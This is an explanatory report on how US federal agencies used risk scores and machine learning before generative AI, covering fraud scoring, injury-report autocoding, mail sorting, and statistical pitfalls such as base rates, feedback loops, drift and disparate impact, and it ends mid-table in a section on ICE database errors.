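# How the US federal government used algorithms and machine learning before generative AI, and the risks these tools carried

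## What is a government risk score, and how does it work?

A risk score is a number that a computer assigns to a case, such as a tax return, an insurance claim or a prisoner's file, to estimate how likely some outcome is or how large it will be. US federal agencies use risk scores because they receive far more cases than their staff can examine. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 142 federal agencies, gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets. More than 7,000 companies must send it financial statements, and a single statement can run to hundreds of pages. With risk scores, the staff can start with the filings that look worst and skip most of the others.

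The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does something similar on a much larger scale. Its Return Review Program screens tax returns before the agency pays refunds. According to *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the program uses earlier years' returns and other data to give a return several scores, each for signs of identity theft or some other refund fraud. The IRS spent more than $400 million building and running the program, Engstrom and colleagues report.

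Tools like these are older than generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Late 2022 is the dividing line because the public gained open access to generative tools then. Agencies soon began using them too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 32 generative uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

This report covers the tools that civilian federal agencies used before generative AI. It leaves out military and intelligence systems because too little public information exists about them, and Engstrom and colleagues omitted them for the same reason. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the use case inventories, the lists of AI uses that civilian agencies must publish each year. The report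 discusses state and foreign systems only where a point depends on them.

### Rules, formulas and machine learning

People use the word "algorithm" for three different kinds of tool. In the oldest kind, an expert writes if-then rules, such as "if the provider number on this claim is on the list of stolen numbers, stop the claim", and a computer applies them. The economist Herbert Simon championed such "expert systems" for government in the 1960s and 1970s. The rule fully explains why the computer stopped a claim, but rules catch only what somebody thought of in advance.

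To build a simple statistical formula, analysts choose a handful of factors they expect to matter, then use data from past cases to calculate how much weight each factor gets. The formula is short enough for a person to read and challenge.

Machine learning means fitting a model to past examples so that it can predict or sort new cases. A statistical formula also fits that description. The main differences are that a modern model may combine hundreds or thousands of variables, and that the fitting procedure, more than the analyst, determines how they interact. Engstrom and colleagues warn that even the engineers who build such a system may not fully understand how it reached a result.

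The line between the second kind and the third is blurry, and the law defines AI broadly. The statutory definition, which OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) reproduces, includes any system that can learn from experience and improve when given new data. The same guidance excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, and adds that simplicity does not disqualify a system. OMB kept both points in the memorandum that has governed agencies' use of AI since April 2025. As a result, a formula with two factors counts as AI if an agency fitted it to data, but a system of a thousand hand-written rules does not, even though either could delay a person's refund.

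Systems in use tend to combine several kinds of model. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, checks claims with its Fraud Prevention System, which ran 74 models in 2014 (Route Fifty, 2014). Some were simple rules, such as a search for stolen provider numbers. Others looked for claims far from a normal baseline or for suspicious networks. Only eight of the 39 models added in the previous year were predictive, meaning that specialists had built them from known cases of fraud. Officials considered these eight more valuable because one predictive model often did as well as several of the others.

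### Building a score from past cases

Suppose the IRS wants to catch thieves who file returns in other people's names and pocket the refunds. It starts with old returns whose outcome it knows. That outcome, "identity theft" or "genuine", is the label. The facts about each return that the model may use are called features. These might include the kinds of facts used by the IRS's 200 actual identity-theft filters in the 2018 processing year, such as the income and tax withholding claimed on the return, the taxpayer's age and filing history, and whether the taxpayer is in prison, according to Tax Notes' *TIGTA Reviews IRS Efforts to Combat Tax-Related Identity Theft*. Choosing features is partly a policy question. On its inventory form, OMB asks agencies which demographic variables, if any, a model explicitly uses.

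The next step is to fit a model. One of the simplest is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability between 0 and 1 using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, so a feature that is common among the thefts and rare among the genuine returns gets a large positive weight.

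A hypothetical model scores tax returns on two features. Each return starts at −5. The model adds 2.5 if the withholding claimed does not match the employer's records, and 1.5 if the taxpayer did not file a return the year before.

- With neither feature, the total is −5 and the score is 0.7%.
- With no earlier return but matching records, the total is −3.5 and the score is 2.9%.
- With a mismatch alone, the total is −2.5 and the score is 7.6%.
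- With both, the total is −1 and the score is about 27%.

An official can see exactly what produced the score in this model. But a mismatch adds the same 2.5 for every taxpayer, whether 19 or 90, unless an analyst thinks to write in an exception.

A random forest drops that assumption. It is made of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "is the refund above $5,000?" and, if so, "did this person file last year?". The computer picks the questions that best separate thefts from genuine returns. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples, so a forest combines hundreds, each built from a different random sample of the old returns and with only a few randomly chosen features available at each question. Combining the trees' results mostly cancels out the quirks. If 135 of 500 trees classify a return as a theft, it scores 27%. The forest can reflect that a mismatch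 matters more for a first-time filer than for a retiree, without anyone programming that in. But nobody can understand a score by reading 500 trees, as they could by reading two weights.

Careful analysts test any model on old cases they did not use to fit it, because a model can do well on the cases it was fitted to by partly memorizing them. The computer then scores the new cases and ranks them from highest to lowest. The agency sets a threshold and flags cases that score above it for an official to act on.

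The SEC's tool for investment advisers works almost exactly this way. Advisers who manage more than $25 million must file a yearly disclosure called Form ADV. According to Engstrom and colleagues, a random forest sorts the advisers into high, medium and low priority, and each flag comes with an explanation that includes a rough measure of which features mattered most. SEC staff then handle the follow-up.

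The SEC cannot observe fraud directly, so it trained the model using its staff's past referrals of advisers to the enforcement division as labels. Referral is therefore the model's prediction target, the exact outcome it is built to predict. It is a stand-in for fraud, and the two can differ. Labels cause other problems too. An agency has them only for the cases it chose to examine (selective labels), a model's own flags can supply the next round of labels (a feedback loop), and conditions change after the model is fitted (drift).

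### Looking for outliers without labels

Everything so far is supervised learning, in which a model learns what to look for from labeled examples. It accounted for nearly 71% of the uses that Engstrom and colleagues found. Sometimes, though, an agency has no usable labels. For example, the SEC knows which traders it has caught for insider trading (trading on secret company information), but it has no list of those it missed, so it cannot safely label everyone else honest.

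Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data that hasn't been labeled with the right answers. In its simplest form, it measures how far a case is from the norm. If clinics of a certain type bill for an average of 20 visits a day, and most bill for between 15 and 25, a computer can flag one that bills for 60 without any record of past fraud. The SEC's ARTEMIS system applies a more elaborate version to stock and options trading. Once staff suspect a trade, they request detailed records from brokers and use the system to check whether the behavior is unusual, given who the trader is and their past trades.

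Outlier scores rest on the assumption that suspicious trading or billing will look different from most other activity. This is reasonable but weak. A clinic may bill for 60 visits because it is the only one for a hundred miles, and a careful fraudster may bill for 22 to avoid standing out. The score therefore measures how unusual a case is, and someone still has to investigate whether there was any wrongdoing.

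### Why most flagged cases can be innocent

A supervised model trained on good labels can still flag far more honest people than dishonest ones when dishonest people are a small share of those it scores.

A model that seems accurate can still flag mostly honest claims when fraud is rare. If 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, there are 1,000 fraudulent claims and 99,000 honest ones. A model that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims will flag 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. The flagged honest claims are false positives, cases flagged although the predicted problem is absent. Precision, the share of flagged cases in which the problem is present, is 800 out of 5,750, or about 14%, so roughly six out of seven flagged claimants did nothing wrong.

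The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the problem is. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest claims wrongly flags many people. The same model would have a precision of 64% if 10% of claims were fraudulent, but below 2% if only 0.1% were. A model's precision in one program is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in another.

None of this shows in the model's accuracy, the figure that software sellers like to quote. The model gets 94,850 of the 100,000 claims right, so it is about 95% accurate, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

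An agency can change the balance by moving the threshold. The figures in the first and last rows below are invented, like the rest of the example, but the pattern holds generally.

| Threshold | Fraudulent claims flagged (of 1,000) | Honest claims flagged (of 99,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| As above | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Lower | 950 | 19,800 | 5% |

A higher threshold avoids flagging most honest claimants but misses half the fraud. A lower one catches nearly all the fraud but also flags a fifth of honest claimants. No threshold avoids both errors, and only a better model or better data can reduce both at once. In practice, staffing may determine the threshold, because an office that can investigate 1,500 claims a year has little use for a list of 20,000.

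A 14% hit rate is rather good for an investigator choosing where to look. The 5,750 flagged claims include 800 frauds, while the same number picked at random would include about 58. But if a computer refused payment based on the score alone, it would turn down 4,950 honest claims.

### Ordering a queue and deciding a case

The same score can be useful or harmful depending on what the agency does with it. According to GAO's *Medicare Fraud Prevention* (2012), a year after its launch, Medicare's fraud system used models to generate automatic alerts, which analysts reviewed in order of priority. The SEC's enforcement tools worked the same way, and staff decided whether to open a case. At the other extreme, the score alone determines the outcome, and nobody reviews the case further.

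Many systems fall somewhere in between, and where they fall now affects which federal rules apply. Under the April 2025 memorandum from OMB, stricter safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can still be high-impact when a human is involved. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum from the director of the government's personnel office, explains that the test is "functional, not formal" and depends on what actually justifies the decision. If officials approve a computer's assessment of job applicants without checking the applications themselves, that assessment is a principal basis for the decision, regardless of who signs it. People tend to defer to computers when they should question them, a habit known as automation bias, so officials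 may not use a system the way its documentation describes.

The previous standard, from 2024, covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which includes many tools that sort cases into queues. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies placed in the stricter category in 2024 and removed in 2025, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not a principal basis for a decision.

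That reasoning is easier to accept for cases at the top of a queue, which a person will examine before anything happens, than for cases at the bottom. If investigators never get that far down the list, a low score in effect closes the case, and no official has made a decision that anyone could review. OMB recognizes the problem in its list of ways AI can cause harm, which includes systems that only inform a decision and systems that take no action and alert no one.

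## How many federal agencies used machine learning before generative AI, and for what?

The best count of machine learning in the federal government before generative AI dates from 2019, when researchers found 157 uses at 64 of the 142 large agencies they examined. The uses ranged from identifying suspected securities fraud to reading handwriting on envelopes, and only about a third were in full operation.

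### From expert systems to data mining

Agencies had been moving toward such tools for half a century. The expert systems of the 1960s and 1970s were an early step, and in 1969 the IRS adopted a statistical formula for choosing which returns to audit. By the 1980s agencies were also using computers to build profiles, sets of traits used to identify people likely to break a rule. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology, described several in 1986. Drug enforcement agents had profiles of likely drug offenders, the IRS had profiles of taxpayers likely to underreport their income, and the FBI had profiles of violent offenders. OTA noted that the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs the records agencies keep about people, did not explicitly cover profiling.

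The Census Bureau found in the early 1990s that writing rules by hand was a slow way to get a computer to assign standard codes to people's occupations and industries. *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing* (Measure 2013) reports that the bureau's rule-based system took 192 person-months to build. Contractors then built a more accurate machine-learning system in four person-months, though that figure presumably excludes the time clerks had spent coding the examples it learned from.

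In the 2000s the usual term was data mining, which GAO's *Data Mining* (2004) defines as the use of databases, statistics and modeling to find hidden patterns and predict future results. Of the 128 departments and agencies GAO surveyed, 52 were using data mining or planned to. They listed 199 projects, 131 of them already running. Sixty-five projects aimed to improve a service or the agency's own performance, the most common goal. Another 24 aimed to catch fraud, waste and abuse, nine of them at the Department of Education. Fourteen analyzed intelligence or looked for terrorists, a use that had attracted much more interest since the September 11, 2001 attacks.

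Well over half of the projects, 122, used personal information, some of it from private-sector data such as credit reports and card transactions. GAO cited an expert's argument that paper files had protected people's privacy because they were scattered across courthouses and offices and were hard to bring together. Data mining weakened that protection even when every record was already public.

### The 2019 survey

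Engstrom and colleagues conducted their survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They tried sending questions to officials, as GAO had, but found web searches more reliable. They started with a directory of about 300 agencies and removed most of those with fewer than 400 employees, along with military and intelligence bodies.

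Between January and August 2019, the researchers searched for each remaining agency's name together with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", read at least the first three pages of results, and then searched the agency's own website. They also drew on congressional testimony, press releases, academic studies and the reports on data mining that agencies must file. They counted a use if the agency had planned, tested or deployed machine learning for one of its core functions. They excluded pure research and software that an agency advertised as "predictive analytics" but that wasn't machine learning in the modern sense.

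The 64 agencies with at least one use make up 45% of those surveyed. In GAO's count 15 years earlier, the share was 41%. Comparing the two figures reveals little about growth because GAO included the Department of Defense and used a definition broad enough to cover ordinary statistics.

Engstrom and colleagues report that about 7% of agencies had 70% of the uses, though that figure seems to treat a department and its bureaus as one agency. In their list of individual bureaus and independent agencies, the top ten account for only 77 of the 157 uses, or 49%. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs has the most, with 12, followed by the SEC with 10. Counting each of the health, justice and homeland security departments as one agency raises the top ten's share to 66%.

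Only 53 of the 157 uses, about a third, were fully deployed. The rest were plans, pilots or partial deployments, so the total is a better measure of agencies' interest than of what they relied on. Agency staff had built 84 of the tools (53%), which surprised the researchers because earlier writing had concentrated on software that governments buy from contractors. Most of the tools used supervised learning, and 78% worked with text or with structured data, such as the numbers on a form. Few used images or sound.

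Computer scientists on the team also graded each tool's technical sophistication. They put logistic regression at the lower end, a carefully tuned random forest in the middle, and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, at the top. They couldn't grade 61% of the tools because there was too little public documentation, and some agency descriptions read more like marketing than technical documentation. Of all the tools, 12% clearly reached the top grade, or 31% of those they could grade.

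A simple model can work well, so the low grades are less worrying than the missing documentation. For three in five uses, an outsider could not tell what method the agency used, and so had little hope of learning how often it failed. The gaps also limit the count, because the survey would miss any tool that nobody had mentioned in public, and an agency that publicized its work would appear to use more tools than one that did not. In 2019, the researchers had no use case inventories to check against.

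### Five types of task

Engstrom and colleagues sorted the uses into five types of task. Twenty-four uses fit more than one type.

| Task | What the tools do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Find or rank targets for investigation | Fraud scores at the SEC, Medicare and the IRS; facial recognition at the border |
| Adjudication | Help officials decide on benefits or rights | Checks for errors in disability decisions; searches for patent examiners |
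| Research, analysis and monitoring | Collect or analyze information that shapes policy | Coding of injury reports; analysis of adverse drug reports and consumer complaints |
| Public services and engagement | Deliver a service or communicate with the public | Handwriting recognition for mail; chatbots on housing and immigration |
| Internal management | Help run the agency | Purchasing support; defense against cyberattacks |

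Tools for enforcement and adjudication can lead directly to an investigation or a refusal, but in a 2020 interview with Federal News Network, Engstrom said the team had found few, if any, fully automated decisions. Many of the other tools sorted documents or objects, and there is unusually good evidence on how well they worked.

### Coding injury reports

Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects about 300,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses. To turn them into statistics, it gives each one up to six codes. If a janitor slips on a wet gym floor and breaks an arm, the codes record the occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the part of the body (arm), the event (a fall from slipping) and the source (the floor). A sixth code records any secondary source. The Bureau can then count, for example, how many janitors were hurt in a year, as Nextgov's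 *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) explains.

Staff used to assign all the codes by hand. Measure, an economist who worked on automating the job, estimated in 2013 that each case took about five minutes, which added up to more than 20,000 hours a year. The work was also difficult because coders had to choose among 840 codes for occupations, 440 for events and 1,400 for sources.

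The Bureau's first model used logistic regression, the same method as in the tax example above, but with hundreds of possible outcomes instead of two. Each word is a feature, with a value of 1 if it appears in the description and 0 if it doesn't. The model has a separate weight for every combination of word and code. For each code *c*, it adds up the weights of the words that appear to get a total, *z*(*c*), and then calculates

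probability of code *c* = e^*z*(*c*) / (sum of e^*z* over all the codes).

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 100%. In Measure's simplified example with three codes, the job title "assistant mechanic" gets probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%, and the computer picks the third code. The real model also used pairs of words, the employer's industry and four-letter fragments of words, which help with misspellings.

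The labels were codes that staff had assigned to earlier cases, and some were wrong. A model that matched them perfectly would have copied the mistakes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the Bureau got more reliable codes for checking the computer's accuracy. The Bureau took a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011, hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it independently. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. On average, any two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time. Some cases have no obvious answer, such as the job title "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two occupation codes.

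The table shows how often the original manual process, which included several rounds of review, and two computer models matched the experts' final codes.

| Code | Manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68% | 75% | 79% |
| Nature of injury | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Part of body | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Event | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Source | 63% | 67% | 76% |

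The neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process. Measure was testing his own system, but the result is fairly convincing because the experts did not know which codes the staff had originally chosen.

Logistic regression, the simpler model, assigned the full code correctly more often than people did, but its errors on events and sources were more likely to be serious. Codes that share their first two digits describe similar things, so an error in the later digits is minor. Judged on the first two digits alone, the manual process got 82% of events and 79% of sources right, while logistic regression got 81% and 77%. All the methods did worse on rare codes than on common ones, which matters if the Bureau wants to notice an unusual hazard.

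At first the Bureau used the model only to review codes that people had assigned, according to Oh (2024) in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*. It then let the computer assign a code when the model's probability was above a threshold, and staff coded the rest. Analysts chose the threshold by testing different levels on the expert-coded sample to find the mix of human and computer codes with the best overall quality, according to Measure in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. This worked because the probabilities were roughly right, so a code with a low probability was more likely to be wrong, and a person might do better.

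In 2014 the computer assigned 26% of the occupation codes and none of the other five types. By 2019 it assigned between 71% and 94% of each of the six types, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The range fell to 50–73% in 2020, rose to 83–95% by 2022, and fell to 72–89% in 2023.

The Bureau published its figures without explaining the two drops, but drift is the likely cause. COVID-19 arrived in 2020, and the rate of respiratory illness in the survey rose from 1.1 to 44.0 cases per 10,000 full-time workers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. About 390,000 cases that year went into a category for other viral diseases that had received none since 2016, according to the National Safety Council, so the model would have had few recent examples to learn from. In 2023 the Bureau began using a revised set of injury codes.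 Measure had warned six years earlier that a new set might force staff to go back to coding by hand until they had built up enough examples. If drift was the cause, the threshold sent much of the extra work to people, as it was designed to do.

The models also changed. A model that only checks which words appear gives the same result for "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man", an example that Oh uses. The neural network that the Bureau used from 2018 to 2020 processed words in order and had learned to treat "RN" and "nurse" as similar. In 2021 the Bureau switched to a language model already trained by others on a large body of internet text, and trained it further on injury reports. The Bureau now also had to check whether its coder had picked up biases from the internet.

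### Reading handwriting on envelopes

The Postal Service had machines that could read printed addresses decades before it had any that could read handwritten ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, its main letter-sorting machine needed 17 operators to read the addresses and type in the ZIP codes. Srihari and Setlur write in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service* that the first system for handwritten addresses went into service in Tampa, Florida, in 1996. Srihari led the university group that helped pioneer the technology.

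The software first has to find the destination address on the envelope. If it picks the return address instead, the letter goes back to the sender. It then reads the address and looks for a match in a national database. Reading an address is easier than reading a handwritten letter because an address follows a standard pattern and must correspond to a real place. If the software finds a match, a machine prints a barcode on the envelope, and cheaper machines use the barcode for the rest of the sorting. If it doesn't, the Postal Service sends an image of the address to a remote encoding center, where a person reads it and types it in. The letter then returns to automated sorting.

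*Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003), a Postal Service paper, reports that machines could read less than 2% of handwritten addresses in 1997 and about 80% in 2003. Over roughly the same period, the number of images that people had to read fell from 24 billion a year to 6 billion, and the staff at the encoding centers shrank from 32,000 to 11,000. Postal Times reports that by 2014 only one of the original 55 centers was still open, in Salt Lake City, and that machines can now read about 99% of addresses.

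These percentages count the addresses that the machines resolved, including any they resolved wrongly. The Postal Service tracked misreadings separately, and its contracts put a dollar value on each improvement in the read rate and each reduction in the error rate. The contracts also specified how a supplier had to demonstrate the gain. *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* explains that the Postal Service paid suppliers only after it had validated the improvement and put it into use. A supplier therefore had less to gain from a machine that guessed at every illegible address.

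### Sorting reports of drug side effects

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines based on clinical trials, which are too small and short to reveal every side effect. So it also collects reports of harm from drugs already on the market, more than 1.8 million in 2017. Manufacturers, who must report the harm they learn of, send in about 95% of these reports. A report doesn't have to show that the drug caused the harm, and many are incomplete or duplicates.

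Engstrom and colleagues describe two pilot projects that used machine learning on these reports. In the first, FDA analysts trained several models on reports of liver failure from 1997 to 2018 to predict from the text whether the outcome was serious. The best model, a decision tree, correctly identified 91% of the serious cases and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the others. The analysts also found previously unknown links between liver failure and certain drugs, especially drug combinations.

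But FDA officials conceded that the results were not accurate enough to use. Part of the problem was the prediction target, because a model can learn to recognize a serious outcome without learning whether a drug caused it. Causation is very hard to determine from the database, which contains only people who came to harm. Suppose it holds 500 reports of liver failure among users of one drug and 50 among users of another. If 100 times as many people take the first drug, the second is more suspicious, but the reports don't include how many people took either drug safely.

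The second pilot, with researchers from Stanford University, had the more modest aim of ranking reports by how likely each was to contain useful information about a safety problem. Three FDA safety evaluators judged a sample of reports, using adapted World Health Organization criteria for whether a drug had caused the harm, and the team trained models on these judgments. The predictions were still quite uncertain, but the ranking could help evaluators decide what to read first. Another option was to make manufacturers submit more of the information in fixed fields, so the FDA would need less software to extract it from free text.

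### Why mistakes cost less and were easier to find

If the Bureau's computer codes a broken wrist as a broken arm, one case moves to a different row of a national table, and nothing happens to the injured worker. If a sorting machine misreads an envelope, the letter arrives late or comes back. A systematic coding error could still keep the people who write safety rules from noticing a dangerous type of machine, and a delayed letter might contain a paycheck. But nobody faces an audit, loses a benefit or has to prove their innocence because of these errors. When the software could not determine an answer, a trained person did the job as before.

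The mistakes were also easier to find because most of the evidence needed to check an answer was in the material. Anyone with the right training can reread an injury report or an envelope. At the usual pace of five minutes a case, three experts would need a combined 250 hours or so to each recode 1,000 injury reports. The Bureau could also sample at random from all the reports, including those that had seemed straightforward. To test a fraud score equally well, an agency would have to investigate a random sample of claims, most of them honest, and even a long investigation might not establish what the claimant intended.

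Some people also have more reason than others to fool these tools. People who address mail usually want the machine to read it correctly, and an injured worker gains nothing by confusing the software that codes injury reports for statistics. But tax cheats and corrupt traders have good reason to learn what a model flags and avoid it.

The FDA's reports fall somewhere in between. Evaluators can label a sample, but they have to judge the likely cause from a brief account that may lack the evidence needed to confirm it. An error could also do more harm than with a letter, because ranking an important report too low could delay a warning about a dangerous drug.

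## How does the data limit what a score can know?

Unlike the Bureau of Labor Statistics with its injury reports, an enforcement agency usually has to investigate a case to learn the right answer. Suppose an agency has 10,000 files and enough staff to examine 500. It examines the 500 with the highest scores and finds violations in 150 of them, so it knows its precision was 30%. But it can't tell from these results how many of the other 9,500 files contain violations. If 1% do, the agency missed 95 and caught most of the violations. If 10% do, it missed 950 and caught about one in seven.

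### Selective labels

This gap in the data carries over to the next model. If the old model gave low scores to small claims, the agency examined few of them, and a new model fitted to the results can't detect that thieves have switched to small claims. The agency also can't easily tell whether another model is better. If the other model would have picked 300 of the same files and 200 different ones, nobody knows what those 200 contained.

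Selective labels also arise outside fraud detection. An employer sees job performance only for the people it hired, and a parole board learns whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them. Suppose the board released a few prisoners with long criminal records because they impressed it in interviews, and most of them stayed out of trouble. A model trained on the records but not the interviews may then treat a long record as a sign of low risk. The SEC's detailed trading records have a similar gap because staff request them only after they suspect a trade.

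### Feedback loops

An uneven split of inspections can persist or grow when an agency uses its findings to decide where to look next. For example, if two districts each have a 10% violation rate and an agency happens to split 100 inspections between them 60 to 40, it would find six violations in the first district and four in the second. If it divides next year's inspections in proportion to these findings, it will repeat the 60-40 split every year. If it instead sends every inspection to the district with more findings, next year's data will show ten violations in the first district and none in the second, which will seem to confirm the choice.

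Counting findings without counting inspections is a mistake. If an agency makes six findings in 60 inspections in one district and four in 40 in another, the rate is the same in both. But if it carries out all 100 inspections in the first district, it can't calculate a rate for the second.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when chance plays a part. The paper studies software that tells city police which neighborhoods to patrol, but its model applies equally well to inspectors. The model uses an urn that holds a red ball for each past finding in one district and a black ball for each in the other. Every day the agency draws a ball at random, sends an inspector to the district of that color and puts the ball back. If the inspector finds a violation, the agency adds another ball of the same color.

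When the two districts have the same violation rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, usually not one half. That value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black, the final share averages 60% and will usually be between 50% and 70%. If it starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. An agency that chose districts by coin toss instead of by its findings would learn that the two have the same violation rate.

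Unequal rates have a more dramatic effect. Suppose inspectors find violations on 10% of visits to the red district and 11% of visits to the black one. Inspections in proportion to violations would be split about 48 to 52. With *R* red balls and *B* black ones, the chance that the next ball added is black is

0.11*B* / (0.10*R* + 0.11*B*).

If the urn contains equal numbers of each color, that chance is 52.4%, so black balls tend to become the majority. More black balls bring more visits to the district they represent, and those visits add more black balls. Nothing counteracts this, so in the long run every visit goes to that district.

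If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color and chance variations cancel out, the agency would need about 150,000 findings before the split reached two to one. An agency that discards old findings, or sends everyone to the top-ranked district, would reach that split much sooner.

Ensign and colleagues simulated the faster version with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per day. Estimates of actual drug use implied that one neighborhood should get 57% of the patrols and another 43%. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first neighborhood's share moved toward 100%. Residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so giving their reports the same weight as patrol findings reduced the error, but did not eliminate it. The simulation with reports optimistically assumed that they matched the true crime rate everywhere.

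An agency can correct the loop by discounting findings from places it visits often. If 60% of visits go to the first district, it discards a random 60% of the findings there and 40% of those in the second. In the example above, that reduces the six findings in the first district and the four in the second to an average of 2.4 each. Weighting each finding by the inverse of the chance of a visit has the same effect. Since the correction changes only the input data, an agency can apply it to software it bought and can't inspect. When Ensign and colleagues tried this on PredPol, a commercial policing program, the split of its simulated patrols stayed around the right level, though it still varied a good deal.

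The method is wasteful because, in this example, the agency discards more than half of its findings. It also fails at a 100 to 0 split, when there are no findings from the second district to keep. It assumes that inspectors are equally good at spotting violations in both districts. The researchers concede that their solution might not work if the recorded rates don't track the true ones.

### Drift and labels based on old decisions

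A model that was accurate when the agency built it can become inaccurate as conditions change, a problem called drift. Suppose 1,000 people claimed a benefit soon after changing their address, and 200 of them were identity thieves. A model fitted to these claims gives a recent change of address a 20% risk. Then a hurricane drives thousands of families from their homes. Now 5,000 claimants have new addresses and 250 of them are thieves, so the true risk is 5%, but the model still scores each claimant at 20%.

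The agency would notice this because its investigators would keep finding honest families. But if thieves stopped changing their addresses, their claims would get low scores and nobody would examine them. Because of these selective labels, the agency might not notice drift that lets fraud through.

Other labels are unreliable from the start because they record an official's decision, which may have been wrong. If two field offices each receive 100 equally strong claims, the first might approve 80 and the second only 60 because its manager reads the rules more strictly. A model fitted to these decisions will treat claims from the second office as weaker. Testing it on other old cases won't expose the problem, because the same manager decided those too and the model will appear more accurate the more closely it matches those decisions.

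*Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) makes a similar argument about hiring software, including a tool at Amazon. If a company's past choices favored one kind of applicant, a model trained on them will favor the same kind, and the people it selects become examples for the next model. The next model's labels then reflect both the company's old judgments and the earlier model's selections. The SEC's model for investment advisers had at least the first of these problems, because its labels were staff referrals.

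### Why leaving race out doesn't solve the problem

Some features predict better for one group than for another. Suppose a benefits program treats a gap in work history as a warning sign. In each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 30 people are dishonest, and 25 of those 30 have a gap. Most people in the first group have steady jobs, while many in the second do seasonal work, so gaps are much more common among honest people in the second group.

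| Applicants with a gap | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Honest | 25 | 275 | 300 |
| Share who are dishonest | 50% | 8% | 14% |

A model with data only on gaps gives everyone with a gap a score of 14%. If the threshold is 10%, the agency flags 28% of the honest people in the second group but less than 3% of those in the first, although the groups are equally honest. This is disparate impact, in which a rule burdens one group more heavily without mentioning that group.

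If the two groups differ by race, leaving race out of the model does not prevent the harm, because gaps in work history are partly a proxy for race. In this example, leaving it out also makes the scores less accurate, since a model that included race could distinguish a 50% risk from an 8% one. The agency could get some of that accuracy without using race by adding a feature for seasonal work.

An agency that keeps no record of race can't see the problem either. It knows that it flagged 350 people and that 50 were dishonest, but not the race of the other 300. The IRS had no record of taxpayers' race and selected returns without regard to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The estimate is a range because the researchers could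 not observe race directly.

An agency can keep race out of a score and still collect or estimate it to test for gaps between racial groups. Estimates based on other personal details can be biased, though. To judge whether a gap reflects real differences, the agency would also need to know how often each group breaks the rules, but it has outcomes only for the people it examined.

### Errors in the source records: *Gonzalez v. ICE*

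The examples so far assume that the facts about each person are correct. A lawsuit against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, concerned incorrect facts. The system searched databases and didn't use machine learning, but a model that used the same records would inherit the same errors.

Gerardo Gonzalez is a US citizen who was born in Los Angeles. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Gerardo Gonzalez v. ICE* (9th Cir. 2020), an ICE agent looked him up in December 2012 after local police booked him on criminal charges. One database listed his birthplace as Mexico, and the agent found no record of a lawful entry because Gonzalez had never immigrated. ICE sent the jail a detainer, a request to hold him for up to five days after he should have been released so that ICE could take him into custody. ICE withdrew the detainer within hours of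 his lawsuit.

By the time of the trial in 2019, ICE had automated much of the process for issuing detainers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019). When police booked someone, a computer compared the person's fingerprints with those on file. A match triggered a search of ten databases, which produced a short summary. A contractor then recommended whether to issue a detainer, and an ICE officer decided. The center that issued many of the detainers did not interview people before issuing them.

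The fingerprint matching was very accurate. ICE generally had the right person, but the records about that person could be wrong.

| Database | Main purpose | Evidence at the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Central Index System | Locate paper immigration files | Admission category wrong for 12% of people in a 2012 government study |
| CLAIMS 3 | Track benefit applications | Error rate near 30%, according to people familiar with it; records deleted after 15 years |
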